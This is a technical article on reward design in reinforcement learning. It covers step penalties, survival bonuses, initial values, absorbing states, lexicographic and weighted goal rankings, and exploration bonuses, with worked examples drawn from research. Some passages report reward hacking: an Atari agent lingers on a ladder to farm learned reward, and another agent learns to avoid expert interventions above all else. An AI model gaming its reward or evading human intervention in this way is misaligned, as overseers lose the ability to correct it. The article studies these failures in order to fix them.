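If an agent can avoid penalties by doing nothing, it may not need an exit. *RLVP* (2026), a paper on training language-model agents, describes policies that collapse into inaction when penalties are the main learning signal. It proposes making the outcome the main signal instead and pairing each penalty with a credit for the corresponding good behaviour. The credit helps only if the agent sometimes behaves that way by chance, since training can't reinforce what the agent never does.

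### When a step penalty is safe

The pit is attractive because it stops the penalty. If the agent instead fell down a staircase and kept losing 1 per step for ever, its total loss without discounting would be infinite. Koenig and Liu (2000) studied traps of this kind in *Representations of Decision-Theoretic Planning Tasks* and showed that, with a penalty for each action and no discounting, the best plan is certain to reach the goal whenever any plan is.

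When the default reward is −1 per step, discounting makes the total penalty for being stuck for ever finite, so an agent may risk getting stuck to save time. Suppose γ is 0.9 and a robot can take a safe route of ten steps or a five-step route with a one-in-ten chance of getting stuck for ever. The safe route returns −6.51 and the risky one returns 0.9 × (−4.10) + 0.1 × (−10), or about −4.69. The robot therefore takes the risky route, although a designer who cares more about arriving than about speed would want the safe one. A reward of +1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere doesn't fix this, because the risky route then returns 0.59 and the safe one 0.39.

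*Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning* (Vasan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) avoids the problem by letting only the goal end an episode. The robots receive −1 per step. If a robot runs out of time, it moves to a new starting position and receives an extra penalty for the reset, but the episode continues and the penalties keep adding up. With a limit of 100 steps and a reset penalty of 20, a robot that times out three times and then needs 25 more steps has a return of −385.

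The researchers compared this plain penalty with a more detailed reward, which penalised a simulated two-joint arm at every step for its distance from the target and gave it a bonus inside the target. Over 30 runs of each, the arm learned more slowly with the plain penalty, but eventually reached the target about three times as fast on the easy version of the task and twice as fast on the hard one. The plain penalty also worked on four real robots, which learned from camera images within two to three hours. However, it depends on the robot reaching the goal by chance early in training. The researchers aimed for at least ten successes in the first 20,000 steps of more or less random movement.

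### Lingering

A positive default creates the opposite problem. Suppose every step gives a reward of +0.1, γ is 0.99, and reaching the goal gives +1 and ends the episode. An agent that wanders forever gets a return of 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10, so it never enters the goal, even from the next square. Fixing this would require either raising the goal's reward above 10 or keeping it at 1 and lowering the default below 0.01.

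*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a case in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, from a 2018 study by Ibarz and colleagues. The agent had to climb a ladder on the way to a key that would complete the level. Its learned reward function gave points for promising positions as well as for success. Completing the level ended the game and all further reward, so the agent stayed on the top rung of the ladder indefinitely, collecting the points there again and again.

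Designers of walking robots often include a positive default on purpose, as a *survival bonus* for every step on which the robot hasn't fallen. *HuMBLE* (2026) gives humanoid robots a constant bonus to keep the total reward positive and discourage them from ending an episode early. The constant "alive" reward in *Shape Your Body* has the same effect.

In *Learning to Locomote*, Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020) trained a simulated two-legged walker with bonuses of 0, 1 and 5 per time step, ten times each, and scored it without the bonus. A bonus of 1 worked much better than 0 or 5. With no bonus, the walker tended to fall forward and had trouble discovering how to walk, and with a bonus of 5 it balanced on the spot and never took a step.

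Standing still was not the best policy even with the large bonus, since a walker that moved without falling would have earned both the bonus and the reward for speed. But the bonus made walking hard to learn, because staying upright forever was worth 500 points in bonuses alone at a discount factor of 0.99, and a clumsy first step put those points at risk. Reda and colleagues tested one learning algorithm on one walker, so the value of 1 is no guide for other robots, whose other rewards may be larger or smaller.

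### How the default affects learning speed

Two reward lists can have the same best policy, yet an agent can take far longer to find it with one than with the other. Koenig and Liu distinguish two common ways to reward an agent for reaching a goal. In the *goal-reward representation*, the agent receives a positive reward at the goal and zero everywhere else. In the *action-penalty representation*, it receives a penalty for every action, usually 1. If the goal is the only way to end the episode and actions have predictable effects, the shortest path is best under both.

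Earlier researchers had concluded that Q-learning without prior knowledge can need exponentially many steps to reach a goal for the first time. In *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, Koenig and Simmons (1996) proved that penalising each action or changing the initial values in the Q-table is enough to make the number of steps polynomial.

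*Exploration with and without a Map*, an earlier paper by Koenig and Simmons, describes a world that shows the difference. It has n states in a row, with the goal at the far end. Each state has one action that leads a step forward and a separate action back to each state behind it. With ten states, the ninth has one action forward and eight back.

Under the goal-reward representation, a Q-table that starts at zero stays at zero until the agent reaches the goal, because both the reward and the next state's value are zero in every update. All actions therefore have the same value, and the agent chooses among them at random. In the ten-state world, it takes about 703,000 steps on average to reach the goal for the first time, and adding an eleventh state would multiply that number by almost ten.

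With a penalty of −1 per action, the value of every action the agent tries falls below zero, so untried actions, still at zero, look better. The agent then needs at most 321 steps in the same world. The case with step size α = 1 and no discounting shows where this limit comes from. If U(s) is the highest value in state s, and s′ is the next state, each step changes the cell for the chosen action from U(s) to −1 + U(s′). The U terms cancel when these changes are summed along the agent's path, so when the agent reaches the goal, the cells of the table sum to exactly minus the number of steps taken.

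No cell can fall below minus the true number of steps from there to the goal, so the journey can't be longer than the sum of these distances, which is 321 in the ten-state world. In general there are at most about n² actions, each with a distance of at most n, so the limit grows as n³. No algorithm that starts without knowing what its actions do can have a better general guarantee. In this world, any such algorithm can need (n³ − n)/6 steps, or 165 for ten states, if it tries actions in an unlucky order. But in some other worlds, an agent that also builds a map needs only about n² steps where Q-learning can need about n³.

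More recent experiments fit this account, though a step penalty helps only if the goal is hard to find. *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search* (2026) uses MountainCar, a standard test in which a weak car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley. When the valley was extended, a penalty of −1 per step made the goal easy enough to find that sending the car back to the start at random times no longer helped. In the standard valley, the car reliably found the goal even with a reward only at the end. *Effects of sparse rewards of different magnitudes in the speed of learning* (2020) reports that a simulated robot learned faster with extra negative rewards at random steps and worse with positive ones, but that very large penalties began to harm performance.

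### Initial values

Whether untried actions look attractive depends on both the default and the starting values in the table. Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat, in *Reward function and initial values*, worked out the relationship. An agent that earns a default of d for ever has a return of d/(1 − γ). If every cell starts at Q₀, the first update away from the goal gives

Q₀ + α(1 − γ)[d/(1 − γ) − Q₀].

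If Q₀ is above d/(1 − γ), the value falls and the agent turns to actions it hasn't tried. If the two are equal, nothing changes and the agent moves at random. If Q₀ is below d/(1 − γ), the value rises, so the agent repeats what it has already done and goes round in circles. A table full of zeros can therefore lead to any of these behaviours:

| Default | γ | Return from earning the default for ever | Early behaviour when the table starts at zero |
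|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.9 | −10 | Tries new actions |
| 0 | 0.9 | 0 | Moves at random |
| +0.1 | 0.99 | +10 | Repeats old actions |

Matignon and colleagues tested different initial values in a maze of 20 by 20 cells, with a default reward of 0 and a reward of 1 at the goal. Values above zero helped the agent find the goal sooner in the first trials, but later it took longer than an agent that had started at zero because it was still exploring. With values below zero, the agent took so long that they reported no results.

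High initial values speed up the search much as a bonus for untried actions does, but they don't change the reward list. As long as the agent keeps trying every action, their influence fades and the best policy stays the same. They are therefore safer than a step penalty in a world with pits. However, Müller and Kudenko (2025) point out in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that initial values are harder to set when a neural network replaces the table. They also tested different starting values in a grid of 25 by 25 cells, with hints added to the reward so that only the best action in each state avoided a penalty. An agent whose table started at zero learned quickly, but one whose table started at 1 or −1 had not settled on a good route after 100,000 steps.

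### The reward after the end

Designers rarely write down one other default, the reward after an episode ends. In the usual mathematics, the agent then enters an *absorbing state*, which it can never leave and where it receives zero reward at every step. Quitting and lingering both occur because the default reward during the episode differs from that zero. An agent that receives −1 per step gains by ending the episode, while one that receives 0.1 per step loses by ending it.

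Both problems would disappear if the default continued after the episode ended. In the lingering example, reaching the goal would then be worth 1 + 0.99 × 10 = 10.9, more than the 10 from wandering about. Müller and Kudenko derive the general rule from the theory of reward shaping. Adding c to every reward leaves the best policy unchanged only if the last step of an episode receives c/(1 − γ) instead of c, which is the discounted value of receiving c at every step forever.

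The hidden zero caused a problem in imitation learning, where a program works out the rewards from expert demonstrations. In one popular method, a classifier, the discriminator, estimates the probability D that a move came from the expert, and the agent's reward rises with D. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, noticed that one common reward formula, −log(1 − D), is never negative, while another, log D, is never positive. The first therefore favours long episodes and the second short ones, whatever the expert did.

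One example has two states and a goal. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. With the positive formula, these moves earn about 0.3 and 0.477, and going back from state 2 to state 1 earns about zero because the expert never does it. At a discount factor of γ = 0.99, an agent that imitates the expert gets a total discounted reward of 0.77. An agent that goes back once before heading for the goal gets 1.06, because it collects the first reward twice.

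On a task with a survival bonus, the same bias can look like successful learning. Kostrikov and colleagues rewarded a simulated one-legged hopper using an untrained discriminator that always output 0.5, so every step earned the same positive reward. The hopper still reached about a third of the expert's score without any demonstrations. On two tasks in which a robot arm had to work quickly, the positive formula failed completely despite 600 demonstrations. The arm succeeded once the program also learned the absorbing state's reward from the demonstrations instead of assuming it was zero.

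Ending an episode can act as a penalty even when the written reward for ending it is zero. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) describes an agent that an expert could stop when it was about to make a mistake. The researchers set the reward for being stopped to zero, but being stopped also deprived the agent of everything it could have earned later. The agent therefore learned to avoid interventions above all else, and its success rate collapsed. The researchers solved this by ending the episode but still counting the estimated value of the state in which the expert stopped the agent.

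Time limits need the same treatment if the designer uses them only to restart training. Suppose a robot earns 1 per step in an endless task with γ = 0.99, so its return is 100. If the program treats a time limit as a real ending, it moves its estimate of the last state's value towards 1. When the robot passes through the same state earlier in an episode, the program moves the estimate towards 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100. A robot that can't detect how much time is left learns a misleading average of the two.

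Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) demonstrated the consequences in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, using a small grid with goals worth 50 and 20 in opposite corners, a penalty of 1 per move and a limit of three steps. An ordinary agent always headed for the nearer goal, even when it couldn't get there in time. An agent given the remaining time stayed put in such cases, which is right if the limit is part of the task. An agent that counted the value of the state at the cut-off went for the goal worth 50, which is right if the limit exists only in training. With this last correction, the simulated hopper learned from episodes of a few hundred steps to keep hopping for at least a million steps.

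### Defaults in software

Designers often take these numbers from the software they use. MiniHack's *Reward Function* documentation lists the defaults for MiniHack, a toolkit for building test worlds from the dungeon game NetHack. The agent gets +1 for reaching the staircase down, which ends the episode, and 0 for dying or aborting. It gets −0.01 for a step on which the game clock doesn't advance, for example because it walks into a wall, and 0 for any other step.

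With these settings, an agent that avoids wasted steps has nothing to gain by dying. But each reward is a separate option, so a user who wants the agent to hurry might change the reward for ordinary steps to −0.01 and leave the reward for death at 0. Without discounting, reaching a staircase 200 steps away then returns about −1, while dying at once returns about 0. To make reaching the staircase the better choice, the user would also have to set the reward for death below about −1.

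## What happens when several entries apply at once?

When a case matches several entries, the rule for combining their rewards can reverse what the agent does. Many designers add the rewards and assign larger ones to more important goals. But a larger reward doesn't guarantee priority, because an agent may be able to collect a smaller one many times.

### One list under four rules

Suppose a robot that delivers mail has this list:

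- floor wet, any driving: −2
- carrying mail, driving towards the address: +3
- everything else: 0

The robot is carrying mail, and the floor between it and the address is wet. Driving on matches both entries, and waiting matches neither.

The author can avoid the problem by writing cases that never overlap. First-order decision processes, which describe situations with logical formulas, do this with case statements in which exactly one condition holds at a time. The author then needs no rule for combining entries, but has to choose a separate reward for cases such as driving to the address on a wet floor. The number of cases soon becomes impractical, as it does when a robot like Smaldino's gets more sensors.

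If the rewards of all the entries that apply are *summed*, the designer needs to specify only one number per condition. Some factored models, which describe a state by several separate variables, add the action's reward to a default reward, so the default counts in every case, not only in unlisted ones.

Under *first match wins*, the order of the lines determines which number the agent receives. A *strict ranking* keeps the numbers separate. The agent compares its options on the top goal and uses the next goal only to break a tie. A strict ranking is also called a lexicographic ordering, because dictionaries order words by their first letter, then their second, and so on.

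| Combination rule | Driving on | Waiting | Better move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases that never overlap | Whatever the author wrote for this case | 0 | Depends on that number |
| Sum | −2 + 3 = 1 | 0 | Drive |
| Sum, including a default of −1 | 0 | −1 | Drive |
| First match, wet floor listed first | −2 | 0 | Wait |
| First match, mail listed first | 3 | 0 | Drive |
| Strict ranking, dry floor above mail | −2, then 3 | 0, then 0 | Wait |

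A strict ranking differs from first match when options tie on the top goal. If the robot had to take one of two wet corridors, first match would give −2 for both, even if only one led to the address. Under a strict ranking, the corridors would tie on the first goal, so the robot would take the one that led to the address.

### Why weights are not a ranking

Ayalew, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling End Users to Program Robots Using Reinforcement Learning*, built an interface that lets people who can't program give goals to a household robot. Users mark each goal as low, medium or high priority, and the robot receives a reward of 1, 3 or 5 respectively in every state that meets the goal's condition. The discount factor is 0.92.

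Suppose a user gives low priority to being in the kitchen and high priority to something that lasts a single step, such as greeting a visitor at the door. Staying in the kitchen forever gives a return of 1/(1 − 0.92) = 12.5, while the greeting gives a reward of 5 once. If greeting the visitor keeps the robot out of the kitchen for seven steps, the robot loses (1 − 0.92⁷)/0.08 ≈ 5.5 and gains at most 5, so it ignores the visitor.

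The interface's planner may look only a limited number of steps ahead. Ayalew and colleagues timed it over 20 "episodes" of value iteration, a method that normally plans one step further ahead with each round. But even 20 steps in the kitchen are worth 10.1, about twice as much as the greeting.

The three numbers work better when both goals are lasting states, such as having no mail left on the porch. A high-priority state that the robot can maintain is worth 62.5, and a low-priority one is worth 12.5. Distance can still reverse the order, since a high-priority state 20 steps away is worth only 11.8. However, few places in a four-room home are that far apart.

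To find a weight that would always work, let G₁ be the return from the high-priority goal, G₂ the return from the low-priority goal, and w the weight on G₁. Let δ be the smallest amount by which two policies can differ in G₁, if they differ at all, and D the largest amount by which they can differ in G₂. Switching to a policy that is better on the top goal then adds at least wδ to the sum wG₁ + G₂ and costs at most D. The sum is therefore certain to respect the ranking if

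w > D/δ.

In the kitchen example, D is 12.5. If the visitor is right there, δ is 1 and the weight must exceed 12.5. If the visitor is 30 steps away, discounting reduces δ to 0.082, and the weight must exceed 152. If the robot's choice changes the probability of an immediate greeting by only one in a thousand, the weight must exceed 12,500.

Each further level multiplies the weight required. With three goals that could each give a reward at every step, and a smallest difference of 1 in each, the whole-number weights would have to be 1, 13 and 176 instead of 1, 3 and 5. When there are finitely many states and actions, a sufficient weight always exists, but the designer would have to know δ to find it.

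Small weights are enough to keep goals in priority order if each goal counts only once per episode. *HPRS* (Berducci, Aguilar and colleagues, 2025) scores an episode by adding 1 if it was safe, ½ if the robot reached its target, and up to ¼ for comfort, such as smooth steering. An unsafe episode can score at most ¾, so it always ranks below a safe one. This ranking holds for single episodes but not for averages. A policy that is always safe and never reaches its target averages 1. A policy that reaches it safely in 80% of episodes, but crashes and scores nothing in the rest, averages at least 1.2.

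Even a reward that its designers call lexicographic may not rank goals strictly. *EvoIdeator* (2026), which trains a language model to write research ideas, checks five primary and four secondary criteria. Its formula gives 5 points to an idea that meets all the primary criteria and none of the secondary ones, but 7 to an idea that meets three primary criteria and all the secondary ones.

Very large weights also make learning harder. With weights of 176 and 1, a 1% error in the estimated value of the larger reward is bigger than the entire smaller reward, so the agent can't learn the lower goal until its estimates for the higher one are very accurate. *LPPG-RL* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) says that extreme weights make inefficient use of training data and still don't guarantee that the higher goals are met. The paper gives this as a reason for developing another method, but doesn't measure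 the effect.

### OBELIX and its ranked behaviours

The box-pushing robot OBELIX never added its goals together. Mahadevan and Connell described it in 1991. It was about 30 cm across and could drive forward or turn left or right by either of two angles. Its sensors produced 18 bits of information, enough for about a quarter of a million states. The task had three parts, and each had its own reward list and its own estimates of what actions were worth:

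| Behaviour, highest priority first | When it applies | Rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Getting unstuck | The robot is stalled | +1 for being able to go forward again, −3 for staying stalled |
| Pushing | The robot is pushing a box | +1 for going forward in contact with it, −3 for losing contact |
| Finding | Always | +3 for going forward with an object close ahead, −1 for going forward without one, 0 otherwise |

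The highest-priority behaviour that applies controls the robot. This applies the first-match-wins rule to whole behaviours instead of single entries. The program never compares the +3 for finding a box with the +1 for pushing one.

The top two behaviours stay active for five steps after their condition ends. Without this extension, the pushing behaviour would switch off as soon as the robot lost the box, so it could never learn to recover the box.

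The reward for getting unstuck resembles the entry that caused the problem in List B, since the robot can earn it only after getting stuck. But the behaviours for finding and pushing each learn from their own reward, so driving into a wall would not increase the reward for either.

Mahadevan and Connell compared this design with a single learner that was always active and received a reward of 1 for pushing a box and 0 otherwise. They tested both with two ways of generalising between similar states. Over 2,000 steps, the robot with the ranked behaviours pushed a box for 72 steps with one method and 65 with the other, while the single learner did so for 35 and 27 steps respectively.

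The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the ranking, because the robot with separate behaviours also received more frequent rewards and its designers had specified when each behaviour applied. Even in its better result, it pushed a box less than 4% of the time. Mahadevan and Connell attribute this partly to the difficulty of detecting boxes with sonar.

### Lexicographic reinforcement learning

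OBELIX's designers decided by hand which behaviour should take over in which situation. In *lexicographic reinforcement learning*, the designer ranks only the goals, and the agent learns what the ranking implies in each state. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) defines the target as a policy that maximises the return from the first reward function, then maximises the return from the second among the policies that maximise the first, and so on.

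Their version of Q-learning keeps a separate table for each goal. To choose an action, the agent

1. starts with all the available actions;
2. keeps those whose value for the top goal is within a small tolerance τ of the best;
3. repeats this for the next goal, using only the actions that remain;
4. picks at random from whatever is left after the last goal.

The update rule changes in the same way. When the agent estimates how well it can do on a lesser goal from the next state, it considers only the actions that remain after comparing them on the higher goals. Otherwise it would make the estimate as if it could later violate the ranking, for example by sacrificing safety for speed.

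Skalse and colleagues prove that, with finitely many states and actions, this procedure converges on a lexicographically best policy under much the same conditions as ordinary Q-learning. The tolerance must also be smaller than the smallest real gap between the values of two actions, which the designer usually can't know in advance.

For neural networks that represent the policy directly, the method first improves the top goal. It then improves the next goal without letting performance on the first fall by more than a small amount. The program enforces this limit with weights that it adjusts during training, increasing the weight on a higher goal whenever performance on it slips, so nobody has to calculate the weights beforehand.

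In randomly generated worlds with 256 or 512 states, training time grew more slowly than the number of goals. Skalse and colleagues also tested the algorithms on tasks where avoiding a penalty for unsafe behaviour took priority over earning a reward for performance. In a pole-balancing task, all their algorithms learned fairly safe policies, and the one based on Q-learning earned the most reward of the safer methods.

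In a simulation of a busy road junction, the car earned 10 for arriving and received a penalty of 1 for each collision. Under every algorithm, it collided about as often as a car driving at random, though the lexicographic algorithms still learned to collect more reward. Skalse and colleagues describe this as failing gracefully, but a designer who put safety first might prefer the car to stay where it is if it can't avoid collisions.

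Qiu and colleagues enforce the ranking differently. At each update, their program calculates which direction of change in the policy's parameters would improve each goal. It then rules out every direction that would, to a first approximation, make a higher goal worse, and moves in the remaining direction closest to the lowest goal's. If the top goal improves in direction (1, 0) and the lower one in direction (−1, 1), the program moves in direction (0, 1).

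That move leaves the top goal where it is, so training could stall before the agent has learned it. To prevent this, the program considers only the top N goals at each update, with N chosen at random, so that it works on each goal at some updates.

They tested the method on a small simulated map where an agent had to stay within the boundary, avoid an obstacle, and reach a target, in that order of priority. Two earlier lexicographic methods, including the one by Skalse and colleagues, earned more reward for reaching the target but failed to avoid the obstacle. The new method met all three goals. When the map had two targets, swapping their ranks changed which side of the obstacle the agent tended to pass. These tests, run by the method's inventors, used variants of one simple world, so they don't show how the method would perform on a real robot.

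### Rulebooks for driving

Ranking also helps when a system plans its actions without learning. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes how the self-driving car company nuTonomy specified what its cars should do. Each rule measures how badly a possible outcome violates it, with zero meaning full compliance. A speed rule, for example, might count the seconds spent above the limit. No outcome is forbidden outright, because a car may face a situation where every option breaks some rule.

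A *rulebook* is a set of such rules with priorities between some of them. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x violates more than y does, there is a higher-ranked rule that x violates less. When every rule has its own rank, this is the strict ranking described above. When some priorities are missing, some outcomes cannot be compared, and the engineers can choose between them. Engineers can also merge rules of equal rank into a weighted sum, so a rulebook can use weights within a level and a ranking between levels.

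In one experiment, the car had to get past a stationary vehicle. When the rule about keeping a safe distance ranked above the one about staying in lane, the car crossed the lane boundary. With the order reversed, it stayed in its lane and passed too close.

In another experiment, a collision was unavoidable. The planner received false data showing that two vehicles had appeared about 12 m ahead, one in each lane, while the car was travelling at 9.5 m/s and could brake at no more than 3.5 m/s². Stopping would take 9.5²/(2 × 3.5), or about 12.9 m, so the car would have hit a vehicle even if both had stood still, and they were slowly approaching. When all collisions counted equally, the car swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more room to brake and the impact was slower. When collisions for which it would be at fault ranked as worse, it stayed in its lane and had a faster impact with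 the vehicle that was driving the wrong way.

Censi and colleagues report that their cars used about 15 rules. They estimate that covering all the driving rules of Massachusetts or Singapore, including rare ones such as not scaring farm animals, would take about 200 rules in a dozen priority groups. They argue that public regulation should set the priorities that concern safety and liability, so that engineers don't have to.

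### Ranked requirements in a single reward

Berducci and colleagues keep a single reward but make the weight of each goal depend on how well the agent is meeting the goals above it. The designer sorts the requirements into safety, target and comfort. Safety has a score S of 0 or 1, while the scores for the target, T, and comfort, C, can take any value from 0 to 1. With one requirement of each kind, the program rates a state as

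Ψ = S + S·T + S·T·C.

A car that is safe, halfway round the track and 80% comfortable has a rating of 1 + 0.5 + 0.4 = 1.9. A tenth of the way round, the same comfort adds only 0.08. If the car hits a wall, S is zero and so is the rating.

The agent receives the change in this rating at each step, on top of a basic reward of 1 for meeting the target. These changes cancel out around any loop, so the agent can't keep gaining reward by repeating one, unlike the corridor robot under List B. Berducci and colleagues prove that, without discounting, the additional reward doesn't change which policy is best.

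An earlier version of the work, Berducci, Aguilar and colleagues (2021), *Hierarchical Potential-based Reward Shaping from Task Specifications*, compared this method with fixed weights and with the expert-written reward for each task. The table gives the share of test episodes in which the agent was safe and also reached its target:

| Task | Ranked shaping | Fixed weights, decreasing with rank | Fixed equal weights | Expert-written reward |
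|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving round a track | 73% | 75% | 69% | 74% |
| Following another car | 99% | 81% | 73% | 97% |
| Landing a spacecraft | 91% | 91% | 91% | 72% |
| Two-legged walking, flat ground | 96% | 43% | 40% | 99% |
| Two-legged walking, obstacles | 85% | 3% | 3% | 29% |

Fixed weights did as well as the ranking in two of the tasks but failed almost completely in the hardest one. Equal weights failed there as badly as decreasing ones, so extreme weights probably didn't cause the failure.

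Under the theorem, the additional reward doesn't change which policy is best. Comfort therefore can't change it either, because the basic reward depends only on the target. The ranking can still influence which policy the agent finds, because several policies may reach the target equally well and training may stop before it finds the best one. The theorem also doesn't cover the discount factor of 0.99 used in the 2021 experiments. In the driving task, adding the comfort requirements raised the share of time with smooth control from 32% to 70%, while the share spent above the minimum speed fell from 89% to 48%.

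### Trivial gains on the top goal

Under a strict ranking, the smallest gain on the top goal outweighs any loss on the goals below it. A delivery robot that ranks safety first would have to abandon all its deliveries if that reduced the risk of an accident from one in a million to one in two million. When outcomes depend on chance, two options rarely tie exactly on safety, so the lower goals would hardly ever affect the robot's choice.

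One experiment by Skalse and colleagues fits this objection. A robot had to cross a large grid with unsafe squares, and at each step it had a one-in-ten chance of moving in a random direction, so passing close to an unsafe square was always risky. The lexicographic learner based on Q-learning was the safest algorithm but earned no reward. The ranking may not be the only cause, because their two policy-gradient learners used the same ranking and earned more than any other constrained method.

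The usual solution is to treat small differences as ties. The rulebook does this for the distance to other vehicles by defining the violation as max(0, C₀ − distance). Once the car is at least C₀ away, additional distance has no effect and the lower-ranked rules determine the choice. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two ways of setting such a limit. A *threshold* is absolute, as in "I need to get there in 30 minutes", while a *slack* is relative to the best possible result, as in "at most 20% slower than the fastest route".

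Suppose a robot has three actions with safety values of 0, −0.05 and −2, and delivery values of 0, 2 and 3. If safety ranks strictly above delivery, the robot takes the first action and delivers nothing. With a slack of 0.1, the first two actions count as equally safe, so it takes the second, which has the higher delivery value. It still wouldn't take the third, however much that action would deliver.

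Recent work still relies on such allowances. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* (2025) plans for one goal at a time, keeping every action within a small slack of the best and using the next goal to choose among them. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes an agent that puts avoiding expected norm violations ahead of its ordinary reward. Without a slack, such an agent would give up any amount of reward to reduce expected violations by even 0.001.

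A threshold can also cause a learning algorithm to fail. Tercan and Prabhu show this for a form of Q-learning in which all values that reach the threshold count as equal. In their maze, the agent's first priority is to reach a goal and its second is to avoid bad tiles. If the goal is worth 10 and γ is 0.9, the final step into the goal has a value of 10, and the steps before it are worth 9, 8.1 and so on. With a threshold of 10, every earlier action falls short, so the agent takes the shortest route and ignores the bad tiles. With a threshold of 8.1, an agent next to the goal may step away from it, because it could still come back and collect the reward, and it can keep doing this for ever without reaching the goal.

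Tercan and Prabhu instead adjust the policy directly, in a direction that improves the current goal while protecting the ones above it. They add a safety margin because a direction that seems harmless to a higher goal can still damage it when the program takes more than a tiny step. In the maze task where reaching the goal came first, 4 of 10 training runs produced a policy that succeeded at least 90% of the time. In another maze, where avoiding bad tiles came first and speed second, 7 of 10 runs did.

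Long rankings can also weaken the performance guarantees for lower-ranked goals. *Efficient Online Lexicographic Generalized Low-Rank Matrix Bandits* (2026) studies an agent that repeatedly chooses between options and learns from the results. Its bound on the reward lost while learning goal i grows with 1 + w + … + wⁱ⁻¹, where w reflects how strongly the priorities affect the goals further down. If w is 0, the ranking adds nothing to the bound. If w is 2, the factor is 7 for the third goal and 31 for the fifth.

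With thresholds and slacks, the designer must also choose numbers again. To set a threshold, the designer needs to know what level of safety is achievable, whereas under a strict ranking the agent just makes safety as high as possible. A slack doesn't require that knowledge, but small losses can accumulate. Skalse and colleagues prove that a slack of τ in each choice can lower the total reward for the top goal by up to τ/(1 − γ). With γ at 0.92, a slack of 0.1 could lower it by up to 1.25.

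## What does an exploration bonus add, and when does it distort behaviour?

Designers add an exploration bonus, extra reward for trying something new, when an agent would otherwise take too long to find any listed reward. But while the bonus lasts, the agent may get more reward by looking for novelty than by doing its task.

### Lists that are mostly zeros

*Computational Theories of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Oudeyer, 2018) describes a humanoid robot that has to move a ball it can't reach. Its only way to do so is to push a joystick that steers a toy crane, which can push the ball. An engineer rewards the robot only for moving the ball fast in the right direction. Most random arm movements don't touch the joystick, so like the agent whose Q-table stayed at zero until it reached the goal, the robot has nothing to learn from until the ball moves by chance.

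Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, tested such a list in a simulated maze of nine rooms. The agent started in the room furthest from the goal and earned 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. With this reward alone, it did not find the goal in any trial. With an added bonus for moves whose outcome it predicted badly, it usually learned to reach the goal every time.

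### Formulas for novelty

The simplest bonuses are based on counts. Strehl and Littman analysed one in 2008 that equals β/√n, where n is the number of times the agent has tried an action in a state and β sets the size of the bonus. The algorithm R-max instead assigns the highest possible value to each action in a state until the agent has tried it there a fixed number of times. When the agent rehearses moves in its own model of the world, Dyna-Q+ adds a bonus of κ√τ, where τ is the number of steps since the agent last tried the action and κ sets the size. This encourages the agent to retry old actions, which is useful in worlds that change, because a path that was blocked earlier may have opened.

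Counting breaks down when the states are camera images or game screens, since the agent rarely gets exactly the same one twice. A *pseudo-count* replaces the count with an estimate. A model assigns each screen a probability ρ based on the screens so far, and after the agent encounters the screen once more, the model raises that probability to ρ′. In the version that Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019) tested in *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, the pseudo-count is approximately

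N̂ = 1 / (ρ′/ρ − 1),

and the bonus is proportional to 1/√N̂. If one more encounter doubles the probability, the pseudo-count is 1 and the formula gives 1. If it raises the probability by only a tenth, the pseudo-count is 10 and the formula gives 0.32.

Other bonuses use prediction error. The agent in the maze had a model that predicted features of its next observation, and its bonus was the model's squared error. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, set the agent an artificial prediction problem instead. A network f with fixed random weights turns each observation s into a set of numbers. A second network, f̂, learns to reproduce those numbers for the observations the agent has had. The bonus is

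‖f̂(s) − f(s)‖².

Neural networks make smaller errors on inputs that resemble their training data, so the bonus shrinks as an observation becomes familiar.

| Bonus | Size | How it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Count | β/√n | Fades with every try |
| R-max | Highest possible value | Stops after a fixed number of tries |
| Dyna-Q+ | κ√τ | Grows back while the agent stays away |
| Pseudo-count | 1/√N̂ | Fades as screens become familiar |
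| Error in predicting the next observation | Squared error | Fades only where the outcome is predictable |
| Random network distillation | ‖f̂(s) − f(s)‖² | Fades as observations become familiar |

### How long a bonus outweighs the list

Suppose β is 1 and an action has a listed reward of 0.05. The bonus 1/√n falls to 0.05 when n is 400, so it outweighs the listed reward until the agent has tried the action 400 times. Over those 400 tries, the agent collects about 38.6 points in bonuses and 20 from the listed reward.

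Now the agent chooses repeatedly between this action and a useless one that earns nothing, always taking the one with the higher sum of reward and bonus. After 400 tries, the useful action's sum is 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.1. The useless action's sum falls to 0.1 after 100 tries, so the agent has wasted about 100 moves on it by then. The agent never tries the useless action more than about 400 times, because after that its bonus is below the useful action's reward of 0.05. The bonus therefore slows the agent down but doesn't change its final policy.

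In general, the limit is (β/r)² tries, where r is the difference between the two listed rewards. It is 4 tries if β is 0.1, and 40,000 if β is 10. The limit applies to each useless action separately, so if β is 1, a thousand of them could take up 400,000 moves.

With the bonus from Dyna-Q+, the agent never stops retrying actions it has neglected. If κ is 0.001, a useless action it has ignored for 2,500 steps carries a bonus of 0.05, so the agent tries it again roughly every 2,500 steps. This is sensible if the environment changes, but otherwise it keeps the agent's reward slightly lower than it could be.

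### The unpredictable screen

A prediction error is a reason to explore only when it reflects novelty, meaning that the model has had too little data. Errors can also persist because the outcome is random, the model is too simple or lacks information needed for the prediction, or its training has failed.

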